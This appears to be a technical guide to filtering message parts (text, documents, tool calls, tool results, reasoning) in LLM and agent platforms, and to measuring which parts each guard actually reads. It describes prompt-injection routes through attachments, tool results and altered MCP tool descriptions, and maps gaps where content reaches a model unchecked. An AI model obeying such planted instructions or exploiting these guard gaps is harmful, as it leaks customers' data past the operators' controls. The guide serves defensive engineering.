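# Filtering and Redacting Individual Parts of Messages in LLM and Agent Systems

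## How messages are divided into typed parts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Many companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents on LLMs filter the traffic to catch personal data, passwords, abuse or instructions that an attacker has planted. A request to a model was once a single string of text, but a message today is a data structure made of components labelled by type. It may hold a sentence that the user typed, a PDF, a request to query a database and the record that came back. Each component is called a *part*, or a "content block" in some interfaces. A filter that handles parts separately can check, change or block one of them and let the others through.

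### From one string to typed parts

The API that OpenAI released in 2020 took a single string, the prompt, and returned a continuation as another string. A developer who wanted a conversation wrote it as a script and stopped the model before it wrote the user's next line. Only the developer's punctuation separated instructions from the user's words.

Chat interfaces, which became the norm in 2023, replaced the script with a list of messages. Each message has content and a *role*, which identifies the party the message is attributed to. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create items*, lists four roles: user, assistant (the model), system and developer. Instructions in the system or developer role take precedence over the user's. Google's older format, described in Google Cloud's *Content*, has only two roles, "user" and "model".

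At first, the content of a message was a string. That became awkward once models could process images and use tools. To offer a model a tool, an application describes a function by its name and the arguments it takes. To use the function, the model produces a *tool call*, which contains the name and a set of arguments, usually in JSON, a notation for nested fields and values. The application runs the function and sends its output back as a *tool result*. A developer could put all this in a string, but the receiving program would then have to parse it, so the content of a message became a list of typed parts. In Anthropic's *Create a Message*, content is either an array of blocks or a string, which is shorthand for an array with one text block.

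Two of the large providers have since gone further and moved tool calls out of messages. OpenAI writes that in its earlier Chat Completions interface, "many concerns are glued together into one object". Its successor, the Responses API, uses a flat list of *items*, in which messages, function calls and function outputs are separate types. Google made a similar change under the heading "From Roles to Steps". Çevik and Schmid explain in *Interactions API* that a user's input, a thought, a function call and a model's output are now each a typed step. *Interactions API* dates the general release to June 2026 and classes the older generateContent interface as legacy, though Google still fully supports it.

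A company that buys from several LLM providers will encounter two layouts for some time. Some providers put a tool call inside a message, while others make it a separate item alongside the messages, where code that searches only inside messages will miss it.

### Part types in the main interfaces

Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies through one interface, defines a content block as a *tagged union*: a structure with a fixed set of possible keys, of which exactly one may be present. AWS's *ContentBlock* states this rule, and AWS's *converse* lists the twelve keys: text, image, document, video, audio, toolUse, toolResult, guardContent, cachePoint, reasoningContent, citationsContent and searchResult. A program can tell from the key what type of data the block contains. If Amazon adds another type, a careful filter will detect the unrecognised key, while a less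 careful one will skip it without warning.

Other model interfaces reach much the same end with a field called `type`. The names differ more than the ideas do:

| Kind of part | OpenAI Responses | Anthropic Messages | Google Interactions | Amazon Bedrock | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | input_text, output_text | text | text | text | text |
| Image | input_image | image | image | image | image |
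| Document | input_file | document | document | document | resource, resource_link |
| Tool call | function_call | tool_use | function_call | toolUse | tools/call request |
| Tool result | function_call_output | tool_result | function_result | toolResult | content, structuredContent |
| Reasoning | reasoning | thinking, redacted_thinking | thought | reasoningContent | none |
| Field that ties a result to its call | call_id | tool_use_id | call_id | toolUseId | id |

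The last column covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting applications to tools. MCP specifies the messages between an application and a tool server. The application then copies what it receives into the tool result format its model provider expects.

The interfaces differ more than the table shows. OpenAI's list of items has 33 shapes, many of them for particular tools. Its file search item holds the queries and, optionally, the text found, so a call and its result share one part. When a model operates a computer, the words it types into a web form are stored in a field of a "type" action, and the result comes back as a screenshot.

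Parts can also contain other parts. A Bedrock tool result contains its own list of blocks, each of which is JSON, text, an image, a document, a video or a search result. Anthropic's *Messages* lets a tool result contain a document, which may itself contain text and images. A filter that inspects only the top level would miss a PDF inside a tool result.

Some parts can point to a file instead of containing it. An OpenAI file part can carry the file's data, the ID of an earlier upload or a web link, and a Bedrock document can point to a file in Amazon's storage. When a part only points to a file, a filter has to fetch the file before checking it. Text also appears in fields that look like labels. AWS warns that a document's name "is vulnerable to prompt injections", meaning that a model may take words in the name as instructions, and it recommends a neutral name.

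Reasoning parts hold the intermediate work that a model writes before it answers. On Bedrock, a readable reasoning block carries a signature that proves the model wrote it, and an application that sends the block back must leave the text and signature unchanged. Another kind of reasoning block contains only data that the provider has encrypted, so an application's filter cannot read it.

Whether an application can filter a tool call before it runs also depends on who runs the tool. In an example from Google, the model uses Google's own search to answer a question about the Super Bowl, and the API returns the search call, the search result and the answer in one response. The search has finished by the time the application sees the call, so no filter on the application's side could have stopped it.

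An MCP tool may return data in a field called `structuredContent`, which can hold any JSON value. For compatibility with older software, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the tool also send the same JSON as a string in a text block. In the specification's weather example, the temperature 22.5 appears as a number in `structuredContent` and again as text in the text block. A filter that redacts only one of these fields leaves the temperature readable in the other.

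### A support agent's exchange

One small exchange will serve as the example throughout. A customer asks a company's support agent about a double charge and attaches an invoice as a PDF. The agent reads the account number off the invoice, calls a tool named `lookup_customer`, receives the customer's record and answers in text. As Bedrock content blocks, with the file's data cut short, the exchange contains these five parts:

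```json
[
  { "text": "Why did you charge me twice in November? I've attached the invoice." },

  { "document": {
      "format": "pdf",
      "name": "attachment 1",
      "source": { "bytes": "JVBERi0xLjcK..." } } },

  { "toolUse": {
      "toolUseId": "call_01",
      "name": "lookup_customer",
      "input": { "account": "C-2051" } } },

  { "toolResult": {
      "toolUseId": "call_01",
      "content": [ { "json": {
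          "name": "Dana Whitfield",
          "email": "dana.whitfield@example.com",
          "phone": 4155550132 } } ] } },

  { "text": "Hello Dana. The second charge was our mistake. We will write to dana.whitfield@example.com when the refund clears." }
]
```

The phone number has no quotation marks around it because the database stores it as a number, while the name and email address are strings. This affects what a filter can do with the phone number field.

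The five parts travel in four messages, and the roles of those messages are a poor guide to where the content came from:

| Part | Role of its message | Origin of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Question | user | the customer |
| Invoice | user | whoever produced the PDF |
| Tool call | assistant | the model |
| Customer record | user | the company's database |
| Answer | assistant | the model |

The customer record appears under "user" because these interfaces put tool results under that role. Anthropic, for instance, has the application put them in the next user message. A policy that relies on the role to apply a rule to "what the user says" would therefore also apply it to a database record. The policy needs to check the type of each part to tell them apart.

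Here is the same exchange in a flat format, with the text of the invoice extracted and everything joined into one string:

> Why did you charge me twice in November? I've attached the invoice. INVOICE 8841 Account C-2051 3 Nov 40.00 3 Nov 40.00 lookup_customer C-2051 Dana Whitfield dana.whitfield@example.com 4155550132 Hello Dana. The second charge was our mistake. We will write to dana.whitfield@example.com when the refund clears.

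A keyword search or a classifier trained on ordinary prose can work on this string unchanged. But the email address now appears twice, and nothing shows that the first copy came from an internal record and the second is about to be sent to the customer. The ten digits might be a phone number, an order number or a parcel code, because the field name that identified them is gone. Turning structured data into a string is called *serialization*, and some methods would keep the field names and the JSON punctuation.

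### What the model reads

Although an interface separates messages into parts, the model processes them as a single sequence of *tokens*, the short units into which software splits text. A *chat template* is a short program, specific to a family of models, that joins the messages in order into one sequence. It adds reserved markers to show where each message begins and ends and who it is from.

The sequence for the support exchange would run roughly as follows. A marker opens the user's turn, the question and the contents of the invoice follow, and another marker closes the turn. The model's turn then opens with its own marker, followed by the name `lookup_customer` and its arguments in a notation the model learned in training. The customer record comes next, between markers for tool output. A final marker reopens the model's turn, and the model writes its answer. Developers of models with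 downloadable weights usually publish the template with the model. Commercial providers apply theirs on their own servers, and their customers normally don't see the finished sequence.

Images and files go into the same sequence and often make up most of its tokens. In Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, a sample question about one picture uses 10 tokens for the words and 258 for the image. The sample request in OpenAI's *Create a model response* asks "what is in this file?" about a letter to shareholders, and the input totals 8,438 tokens. A filter that read only the text part of that request would check the five-word question and miss the letter.

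Boundaries in the JSON may also disappear before the model receives the messages. Anthropic merges consecutive messages from the same role into a single turn, so two user messages that a filter judged separately reach the model as one. A boundary that survives is only one or a few tokens in a long sequence. The model is trained to treat these tokens as boundaries, much as it is trained to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, but such training doesn't guarantee that it will, and text inside a document may be written to imitate them.

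### What a guard does

A *guard*, or *filter*, is any rule, classifier or model that checks content against a policy. It can be a pattern that matches card numbers, a small classifier that scores each passage for abuse, or a second LLM with the policy in its instructions. A guard can allow content, redact it or block it. Redacting removes a span or replaces it, for example by swapping an email address for a placeholder, and lets the rest through. Blocking withholds all of the content.

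API7's *Guardrails* describes a working example, the company's AISIX gateway. A gateway is a server through which a company routes its traffic to models and tools. Suppose the support agent reaches `lookup_customer` over MCP through this gateway. The gateway first checks the arguments of the tool call, here the account number. If a guard blocks them, the call never reaches the tool. Otherwise the lookup runs, and the gateway checks the record before returning it to the agent. A block at this second check keeps the record from the agent, but the tool has already run. That hardly matters for a lookup, but if the tool sends money or deletes files, the block comes too late to prevent the damage.

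Either kind of block produces a failed tool result with a short text that names the guard and does not repeat the offending content. The agent can read this text, tell the customer that it has no access to the record, and continue. When a guard blocks traffic to or from the model, AISIX instead returns an HTTP 422 error, and the application must handle the failed request.

Redaction also depends on the data type. The gateway's guard for personal data can mask the email address in Dana Whitfield's record because it is a string. The guard cannot rewrite numbers, so when it matches the phone field, which is stored as a number, it blocks the entire result. If the database had stored the phone number as text, the agent would have received a usable record with two placeholders.

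A guard that checks parts separately can block one part and leave the rest of the message intact. If a customer sends a question with a PDF invoice containing a bank account number that the model should not see, a guard for whole messages has to reject both, while a guard for parts can withhold only the PDF. A guard for parts can also apply different rules to the same words depending on where they appear. An email address is harmless in the agent's answer to its owner, but it is a leak in the arguments of a tool that posts to a public forum. Amazon Bedrock has a part type, guardContent, that lets an application mark the content its guardrail should assess. If a message has no guardContent block, the guardrail assesses the whole message. The application's developer therefore decides how much the guardrail assesses, and may make a poor choice.

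A guard that checks one part at a time has less context than one that checks the whole message, and it may have to wait before it can evaluate that part. When Google streams a response, for example, the arguments of a function call arrive as fragments of JSON that mean little until the last one arrives. Parts also depend on one another. Bedrock requires a text block with every document, so a guard that deletes a customer's question but leaves the attached invoice produces an invalid message. Similarly, a tool result makes sense only with the call that has the same ID.

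## Which parts of a message a filter reads

A guard can catch violations only in the text it receives, and the code that extracts that text from a message's parts often extracts less than people expect. A company may turn on a filter for personal data and learn months later that it read every customer's question but none of the database records. *Coverage* is the share of parts, fields or characters in the traffic that a guard reads. Low coverage limits even an accurate guard. A classifier that catches 99% of the violations it reads will catch less than half of all violations if half of them are in parts it never receives.

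### Taking a coverage inventory

A coverage inventory is a table with one row for every place where content can travel. Making one takes four steps:

1. List every part and field. The provider's schema shows what can arrive, and a sample of logged traffic shows what does. Follow nested parts to the bottom, and include labels such as document names. Content also travels outside the messages, in the system prompt and in the *tool definitions*, the descriptions and argument schemas that tell the model which tools it has.
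2. Find out what the filter extracts from each row. The vendor's documentation is a start, and the extraction code is better evidence where the vendor publishes it. A harmless test string planted in the row settles any doubt.
3. Mark each row as read, skipped or conditional, and write out the condition: "only if the value is a string", say, or "only when the response is not streamed".
4. Compute two ratios over the sampled traffic:

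> coverage by part = parts read ÷ all parts
>
> coverage by character = characters read ÷ all characters

A conditional row counts as read only for messages that met its condition. The first ratio gives a one-word tool call the same weight as a forty-page contract, while in the second a long harmless document outweighs a password. A team needs both ratios and the rows behind them, because neither ratio shows whether the unread parts are sensitive.

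### Amazon Bedrock's Converse interface

An application on Amazon Bedrock sends messages to a model through an operation called Converse. It can attach a *guardrail*, a stored set of filters for such things as harmful content, banned topics, particular words and personal data. For applications that use tools, AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists three things that no filter in the guardrail evaluates: tool results, tool definitions and the tool call arguments that the model generates. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also excludes reasoning blocks. Set against Bedrock's twelve types of content block, this gives the following inventory:

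| Where the content is | Mark | Condition or comment |
|---|---|---|
| text | conditional | read unless a guardContent block appears in the messages |
| guardContent | read | |
| toolUse (arguments) | skipped | |
| toolResult | skipped | |
| reasoningContent | skipped | |
| image | conditional | only the filters for harmful content cover images |
| document, searchResult, citationsContent, audio, video | not stated | |
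| cachePoint | no content | marks a position for caching |
| Tool definitions | skipped | |
| System prompt | conditional | needs its own guardContent block |

A row marked "not stated" should count as skipped until a test shows otherwise. AWS's general rule is that a guardrail assesses the whole message when there is no guardContent block. Taken literally, this would include documents and tool results. But the more specific field table excludes tool results, so the general rule is weak evidence that the guardrail reads documents.

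The support exchange shows what this means in practice. Counting only values, without field names, it has 288 characters:

| Part | Characters | Read by the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 67 | yes |
| Invoice | 51 | not stated |
| Tool call | 6 | no |
| Customer record | 50 | no |
| Answer | 114 | yes |

The guardrail certainly reads two of the five parts (40%) and 181 of the 288 characters (63%). The share of characters is this high only because the example's customer record is so short. With a 5,000-character record, it would fall to about 3%.

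The guardrail also skips the parts it should read. Dana Whitfield's email address appears in both the record and the answer, but the guardrail reads only the answer. If the company had set it to mask email addresses, it would hide Dana's address from Dana, while the model would still receive the address and her phone number from the record.

The same guardrail can read different parts of a message when traffic takes another route. Agentgateway, a gateway for LLM traffic, can send content to a Bedrock guardrail itself. According to agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a guard on requests reads the system prompt, ordinary message text and tool results by default. A company that sends some traffic straight to Bedrock and some through a gateway therefore needs a separate list of the parts read on each route, even if both use the same guardrail ID.

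### Selecting content with guardContent

An application can limit what the guardrail checks by wrapping content in a guardContent block. In an example from AWS, a user message contains an instruction, "Only answer with a list of songs.", followed by a wrapped request, "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." The guardrail bans heavy metal as a topic, so it blocks the request. Its *trace*, an optional record of what it did, shows that it checked only the 39 characters of the wrapped request, or 54% of the message's 72 characters.

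The trace is convenient, but it can't replace an inventory. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* counts text characters and images, but not audio or video. *GuardrailImageCoverage* defines the image total to include unguarded images, but *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* doesn't specify which parts of a message count toward the text total. If tool results are left out, a request could show 100% coverage even though it contains a long record the filter didn't read. A team should therefore calculate coverage using totals from its own logs.

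If any message in a request contains a guardContent block, the guardrail skips all unwrapped content, including text it would otherwise have checked. For example, a developer of the support agent might wrap the customer's latest question to save the cost of checking the conversation again. Any other text sent with the request, such as a note from another system, would then also go unchecked.

AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* justifies this kind of selection by arguing that developers write system prompts themselves and that guardrails may already have evaluated the conversation history. The second reason holds only for the parts of the history that an earlier check read, and no earlier check read the tool results.

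The page describes a similar mechanism for InvokeModel, an older operation that takes a prompt in the model's own format. There the application marks text with tags inside the prompt. Without any tags, the guardrail processes the complete prompt, but its filter for *prompt attacks* (attempts to override the developer's instructions) doesn't work.

AWS also contradicts its own rule about unwrapped content. One example uses *contextual grounding*, a check of whether an answer is supported by its sources. The source and the question are in wrapped blocks, and background information is in an unwrapped block. The grounding check ignores the unwrapped block, but a word filter that bans "background" still evaluates it. The rule and the example would be consistent if wrapping blocks for grounding didn't change what the other filters read, but the documentation doesn't confirm this. Until a team has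 tested this, it should assume that unwrapped text is unprotected and that a word filter may still block it.

The other inconsistency concerns system prompts. The field table lists their text as evaluated, but further down the page AWS writes that a guardrail doesn't assess a system prompt without a guardContent block. A grid of the possible combinations repeats this and shows that wrapping content in the messages has no effect on the system prompt, or vice versa. These two detailed statements are a better guide than the table, which puts system prompts, user input and model responses in a single row, so the inventory marks system prompts as conditional.

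An administrator can override developers' choices about which parts of a message a guardrail reads. Bedrock lets a company enforce one guardrail on all its accounts, and AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes a setting that ignores the tags developers add. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, which announced the feature's general availability in April 2026, named the two options Comprehensive and Selective. Comprehensive applies the guardrail to everything regardless of tags, and AWS calls it "the safer default" for a company that doesn't want to rely on callers. AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* lists separate settings for messages and system prompts, but neither mentions tool results, so a team that chooses Comprehensive still has to test whether the guardrail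 reads them.

### Gaps in a sample hook for tool calls

An application can cover tools by calling the guardrail directly at other points. In August 2026, AWS published sample code for this in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*. Strands is a toolkit for building agents. The sample uses *hooks*, functions that the toolkit runs at fixed moments, to check content before the agent starts, before each tool call and after each result. The hooks call ApplyGuardrail, which runs a guardrail without calling a model. This operation accepts only text or images, so the hooks have to turn everything else into text first, and coverage depends on the few lines of Python that do this.

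The first function, `validate_inbound`, goes backwards through the messages to the latest one with the role "user", checks each block in it that has a `text` field, and then stops. In the support exchange, it reads Dana's question and skips her invoice.

The second function, `validate_input`, goes through the values of the tool call's arguments. It checks a value only if `isinstance(param_value, str)` is true, meaning that the value is a string at the top level. The account number "C-2051" passes this test. Suppose, though, that the agent also had an email tool with these arguments:

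```json
{ "to": ["dana.whitfield@example.com"],
  "message": { "subject": "Refund", "body": "Your card ending 4417 ..." } }
```

The value of `to` is a list and the value of `message` is an object, so the hook would check nothing and the email would go out.

The third function, `validate_output`, collects the `text` blocks of a tool result, joins them and sends them to the guardrail. It ignores JSON, documents, images, videos and search results. When a result has no text block, the joined string is empty, and the function returns without calling the guardrail. The customer record is a JSON block, so all of it reaches the model unchecked.

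The hook works as intended for the sample's two demonstration tools, which each take one string and return one string, but problems arise when a developer copies it into an agent with more complex tools. If the company uses the hook alongside the ordinary Converse guardrail in the support exchange, it checks only six more characters, those of the account number, which raises coverage from 63% to 65% of characters.

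The repair is a *recursive walk*, a function that calls itself on every nested value until it reaches plain text and numbers:

```python
class UnreadPart(Exception):
    pass

def leaves(value, path="input"):
    """Yield (path, text) for every field name and value, at any depth."""
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        for key, child in value.items():
            yield path, str(key)
            yield from leaves(child, f"{path}/{key}")
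    elif isinstance(value, list):
        for i, child in enumerate(value):
            yield from leaves(child, f"{path}/{i}")
    elif isinstance(value, (str, int, float)):
        yield path, str(value)
    elif value is not None:
        raise UnreadPart(path)            # raw bytes, for example

def result_leaves(result):
    """Walk a tool result, and refuse any block that is not text or JSON."""
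    for i, block in enumerate(result.get("content", [])):
        for kind, body in block.items():
            if kind not in ("text", "json"):
                raise UnreadPart(f"content/{i}/{kind}")
            yield from leaves(body, f"content/{i}/{kind}")
```

For the customer record, `result_leaves` produces six strings: three field names and three values, including the phone number converted to text. The function includes field names because some tools accept arbitrary ones, and a model can put sensitive content in a name as easily as in a value. The path records where each string came from, which a later redaction step will need.

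The hook should collect all the strings before it checks any of them. If the walk raises `UnreadPart`, the hook should block the tool call or result, or pass the part to code that can extract its text. With the walk added, the two guards together read four of the five parts and 82% of the characters. The remaining part, the invoice, needs a PDF extractor.

A newer operation, InvokeGuardrailChecks, takes messages made of typed blocks, but it still requires this conversion. According to AWS's *Concepts*, text is the only block type supported so far, and the only roles are system, user and assistant. The application therefore has to extract the text of a tool result and choose which of the three roles to send it under.

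### LiteLLM and the unread tool_result block

Many companies use a gateway to extract the text for them. One such gateway is LiteLLM, which gives applications one interface to many model providers. In the setup described in LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, LiteLLM extracts text and images from a request, sends them to an outside guard and applies the guard's verdict. The guard can read only what LiteLLM extracts.

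Anai-Guo (June 2026) reported in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks* that this extraction missed tool results in Anthropic's format. The code looked for a field called `text` in each block, but a `tool_result` block keeps its text in `content`, so the code skipped it without an error. File contents, API responses and database rows in these blocks went to the model unchecked. The proposed 18-line fix read `content` whether it was a string or a list of blocks.

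An automated reviewer then found a second fault. After a guard redacted some text, LiteLLM wrote the new version to the `text` field, even for a tool result, which keeps its text in `content`. Nothing used the redacted copy in `text`, so the guard would have reported success while the model received the secret. Anai-Guo changed the code to record the exact position of each piece of text and write the redacted version back there.

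Another reviewer pointed out that LiteLLM has a setting that exempts tool messages from checks. The setting applies to messages with the role "tool", but Anthropic puts tool results in user messages, so the new code would scan content that an operator had chosen to exempt. That comment was unresolved in early June 2026, and the project had not merged the fix.

Fiddler sells a guard for personal data and secrets, but its *LiteLLM Guardrails* does not claim that the guard redacts tool results, because the scanner receives them only if the LiteLLM gateway extracts them. NeuralTrust, another vendor, attaches the same condition to its coverage of tool content. An operator therefore has to test the installed version of LiteLLM, since neither a vendor's feature list nor the existence of a fix proves that tool results reach the guard.

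The guard may also skip some of what it receives. LiteLLM sends Fiddler's guard the extracted text, images, tool definitions, tool calls and a structured copy of the messages, but Fiddler scans only the text and the tool call arguments. By default it stops after 50,000 characters, and in its default failure mode any remaining message text goes through unscanned. In a conversation with 60,000 characters of message text, it would scan at most 83% of that text. The inventory needs a column for each stage, and a row counts as read only if every stage passes it on.

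For requests, a guard's developer can avoid depending on LiteLLM's extraction by having the guard run its own recursive walk over the structured copy of the messages. This copy contains the messages in OpenAI's format, but the setting `forward_messages_as_sent` makes LiteLLM forward them as the client sent them, including blocks that OpenAI's format doesn't define. LiteLLM doesn't provide a structured copy for responses.

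### Listing what to scan or what to skip

The sample hook and LiteLLM's extraction code both scan only the fields on a list, called an *allowlist*. A filter can instead use a *denylist*, scanning everything except the parts listed. The two approaches can cover the same parts at first, but when a provider adds a new type of part, only the denylist filter scans it without being updated.

Providers add types often enough for this to matter. An older version of AWS's Ruby library, preserved in RubyDoc.info's *Class*, has nine types of content block for Converse. Converse now has twelve, having added audio, citations and search results. Tool results could once contain only the four types in AWS's *ToolResultContentBlock* (documents, images, JSON and text), but can now also contain search results and video.

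With an allowlist from the earlier period, a search result would go to the model unchecked, with no error or log entry. With a denylist, it would go to the guard from the first day. The guard would check the result's text if it could extract it. Otherwise, the guard would have to fail open or fail closed, and failing closed might stop the support agent from answering anyone until a developer wrote an extractor.

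An allowlist can also be hard to change safely. agentgateway's *About guardrails* describes a `scope` setting with four values: the system prompt, messages, tool call arguments and tool results. By default, a guard on requests reads all of these except tool call arguments. An operator might set the scope to tool call arguments, intending to add them to the default. But the setting replaces the default, so the guard would then read only the arguments.

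Looking at `scope` alone doesn't show all the traffic that goes unchecked. Agentgateway runs no guards on some kinds of traffic, including embeddings requests (which turn text into lists of numbers for search) and requests it passes through unchanged. By default, it doesn't check streamed responses either.

Scanning every part of a message takes longer and, with a commercial guard, often costs more. It can also produce false positives, because encoded images and signatures are long, random-looking strings that a filter may mistake for passwords, and a ten-digit order ID can look like a phone number. It therefore makes sense to skip some parts, such as cache markers, identifiers that the application generated, and reasoning that the provider has encrypted. AWS also suggests skipping search results from trusted sources. This is riskier, because it stops being safe as soon as someone adds an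 untrusted source to the index, and the filter's configuration won't show the change.

For most teams, it is best to list every known type as either scanned or exempt, with a reason for each exemption. A type on neither list is then an error, as in the recursive walk above. The team can decide in advance how the filter handles that error. The filter should withhold the part if its content comes from outside the company, such as a web page in a tool result, but it might let low-risk internal content through and alert a developer.

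A team that widens coverage in this way will see new false positives, because the guard now reads material it didn't read before. Agentgateway has an audit mode for this, in which a guard records what it would have blocked but lets the content through unchanged. Even in audit mode, though, agentgateway rejects traffic when an external guard is unreachable, unless the operator has set the guard to fail open.

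## Choosing a check for each kind of part

Even when a guard can read every part of a message, its policy needs a separate check for each type of part. Instructions, for example, are normal in a customer's question but suspicious in an invoice. Each check also has to run early enough to prevent harm.

### A policy for the support agent

The table below sets out such a policy for the support exchange. It also includes the definition of `lookup_customer` and the model's reasoning, which the exchange didn't show.

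| Part | Who wrote it | What could go wrong | Check | When it must run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text (Dana's question) | the customer | an attempt to override the company's instructions; a card number typed by mistake | classifier for prompt attacks; pattern for card numbers | before the model reads the question |
| Document (the invoice) | whoever made the PDF | hidden instructions to the model; bank details | classifier for planted instructions; patterns for bank details | before the model reads the invoice |
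| Tool definition | the tool's developer | a changed description that redirects the agent | comparison with an approved copy; human review of changes | whenever the application loads the list of tools |
| Tool call (`lookup_customer`, "C-2051") | the model | a lookup of someone else's account | rule that the account belongs to the signed-in customer | before the tool runs |
| Tool result (the customer record) | the company's database | more personal data than the agent needs | redaction by field; classifier for planted instructions if outsiders can edit a field | before the model reads the record |
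| Reasoning | the model | private data or harmful detail that ends up on a screen or in a log | keep it off both, or apply the checks for final text | before anyone displays or stores it |
| Final text (the answer) | the model | another customer's data; abuse | comparison with the signed-in customer's data; content classifier | before the customer sees it |

Dana's question and her invoice need separate classifiers because the likely attacker is different. Microsoft makes this distinction in Prompt Shields, its detector for attacks on a model's instructions. In a *user prompt attack*, the user tries to get around the rules, for instance by having the model play a character who has no rules. In a *document attack*, a third party hides instructions in a file, email or web page, and the user may be the victim. Microsoft's example is a document that tells the model to announce on the company's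 blog that its security has been breached. An employee who runs the blog might legitimately type the same sentence, so a detector needs information about which part the sentence came from.

Document attacks can also arrive in tool results. A web page that a tool fetches is as risky as an attachment, and so is a customer record if customers can edit their own names or addresses.

Tool definitions are hard for a classifier to judge because they are supposed to contain instructions. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which someone upstream changes the description of an MCP tool that a company already uses. The agent then follows the new description much as it would follow a changed system prompt. Each step looks legitimate because the company has approved the tool, the database query runs with the analyst's own permissions, and the data goes to a server on the company's allowlist. A guard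 that examined these steps one at a time could easily pass them all. Comparing the description with the version the company approved would reveal the change before the agent acted on it.

Tool calls are where ordinary text filters fit worst. If a customer attached someone else's invoice, the support agent would take the account number from it, look up that person's record and perhaps reveal what it found. A filter for abuse or personal data has no reason to flag the string "C-2051". A short rule can stop the lookup:

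```python
def check_lookup(call, session):
    """Allow a lookup only for the customer who is signed in."""
    if call["input"].get("account") == session["account"]:
        return "allow"
    return "block"
```

The rule works because `session` comes from the company's login system, not the messages. If the application filled in `session` from the messages, whoever wrote the invoice could influence both sides of the comparison.

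*AgentTrust* (2026) makes a similar point about Llama Guard, a family of models that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file on a computer depends on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. A rule that checks the command itself avoids this problem, but it has to interpret the arguments the same way the tool will. For example, a guard in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, restricts file writes to a single folder. It works out the file's final location before comparing folders, because a path can start with the right folder's name and still lead somewhere else.

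Some tool calls need a person's judgement. In Pydantic's toolkit, a guard on a tool call can allow it, block it, change its arguments, ask the model to try again or hold it for human approval. A company might let the support agent issue small refunds on its own and hold larger ones for approval. Approval isn't an option for a tool result, since the tool has already run. The guard can still ask the model to try again, but that runs the tool a second time and could issue a second refund.

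The check on final text must also run before the customer sees that text. If the application streams the answer, the customer sees the opening words before the model has written the rest, so a guard that waits for the complete answer runs too late to block them. Pydantic offers a separate guard for streams that holds back each text, reasoning or tool call part until it is complete.

### Microsoft Foundry's four intervention points

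Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers several of these checks as settings. A Foundry guardrail is a collection of *controls*. Each control specifies a risk, the *intervention points* at which to scan for it and the action to take. The four intervention points are user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points are in preview and work only for agents built in Foundry's agent service.

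In Microsoft's examples, a control for hateful content at the tool call point scans what the agent is about to send to a tool. If it finds hateful content, Foundry doesn't run the call, and the agent stops until the user writes again. A control for document attacks at the tool response point scans everything the tool returned. If it detects an attack, the agent stops immediately and doesn't save the content.

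Most of the available controls are text classifiers for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, prompt attacks, copyrighted material and personal data. An exception is task adherence, also in preview, which looks for tool calls that don't fit the user's request. None of the listed risks concerns whether Dana Whitfield owns account C-2051, so a company that built the support agent in Foundry would still have to write that rule itself, either in the tool or in front of it.

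Three features of Foundry's design deserve attention before a team relies on it.

In Microsoft Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail has a control for violence on input and output, and the agent's guardrail has a stricter one at the same two points. Foundry doesn't scan tool calls or tool responses for violence, because the agent's guardrail has no control there. A team that wrote an agent guardrail with only tool controls would lose the input and output checks that the agent had inherited from its model.

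Whether the tool controls work also depends on the type of tool. Microsoft lists eight supported types, including Azure Functions, OpenAPI and Browser Automation. The controls have no effect on any other tool, so an agent's guardrail can look complete while one of its tools goes unchecked.

A control on a model can either block content or annotate it, which means reporting a detection and letting the content through. A control on an agent can only block, so a team can't count a tool control's false alarms on live traffic before the control starts stopping conversations.

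Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) has since announced a broader scheme, the Agent Control Specification, an open standard with five checkpoints: input, LLM, state, tool execution and output. Companies write the policy in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and can move the file between agent frameworks. The announcement also introduced a questionnaire in Foundry that, according to Microsoft, asks about an agent's users, data and tools, then recommends controls and places them at the four intervention points.

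### AWS's three checkpoints

AWS recommends different levels of checking for the three checkpoints in its sample hook for the Strands toolkit. User input gets a full guardrail, with filters for personal data, harmful content and banned topics. Tool calls can have a lighter check, such as a pattern match, a guardrail made for that tool or a *schema check*, which tests whether the arguments have the expected fields and types. AWS suggests that checks on tool results focus on unwanted content in material from outside the company.

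A developer can also register the hook several times, with a different guardrail and list of tools each time. In AWS's example, a web search tool gets strict content filtering and personal data detection, because it brings in pages from sites the company doesn't control. A customer data tool gets only personal data detection. The support agent could use the same arrangement if it were given a search tool.

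The sample code doesn't separate the tools as fully as this suggests. The function that checks the user's message ignores the list of tools, so with two hooks registered, both guardrails check every user message. If the customer data guardrail blocks personal data, it would reject a question that contains the customer's own email address, even when the agent doesn't need to look anything up. The code also checks only whether a guardrail intervened and discards any masked text it returns. If a guardrail masked one email address in a tool result, the agent would therefore lose the whole result.

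AWS calls the last checkpoint "outbound data validation", but in the code it checks what a tool returns, not what the agent tells the user. The ordinary guardrail attached to the model checks the final answer.

| | Foundry | AWS sample hook |
|---|---|---|
| User text | user input point | before the agent starts |
| Tool call | tool call point, supported tools only | before each call, any tool in Strands |
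| Tool result | tool response point, supported tools only | after each call, any tool in Strands |
| Final text | output point | separate guardrail on the model |
| Tool definition, reasoning | no checkpoint | no checkpoint |
| Different policies for different tools | no, one set of controls per agent | yes |
| After a blocked tool call | agent stops until the user writes again | agent receives a refusal and continues |
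| Custom rules | outside the guardrail | in the hook |

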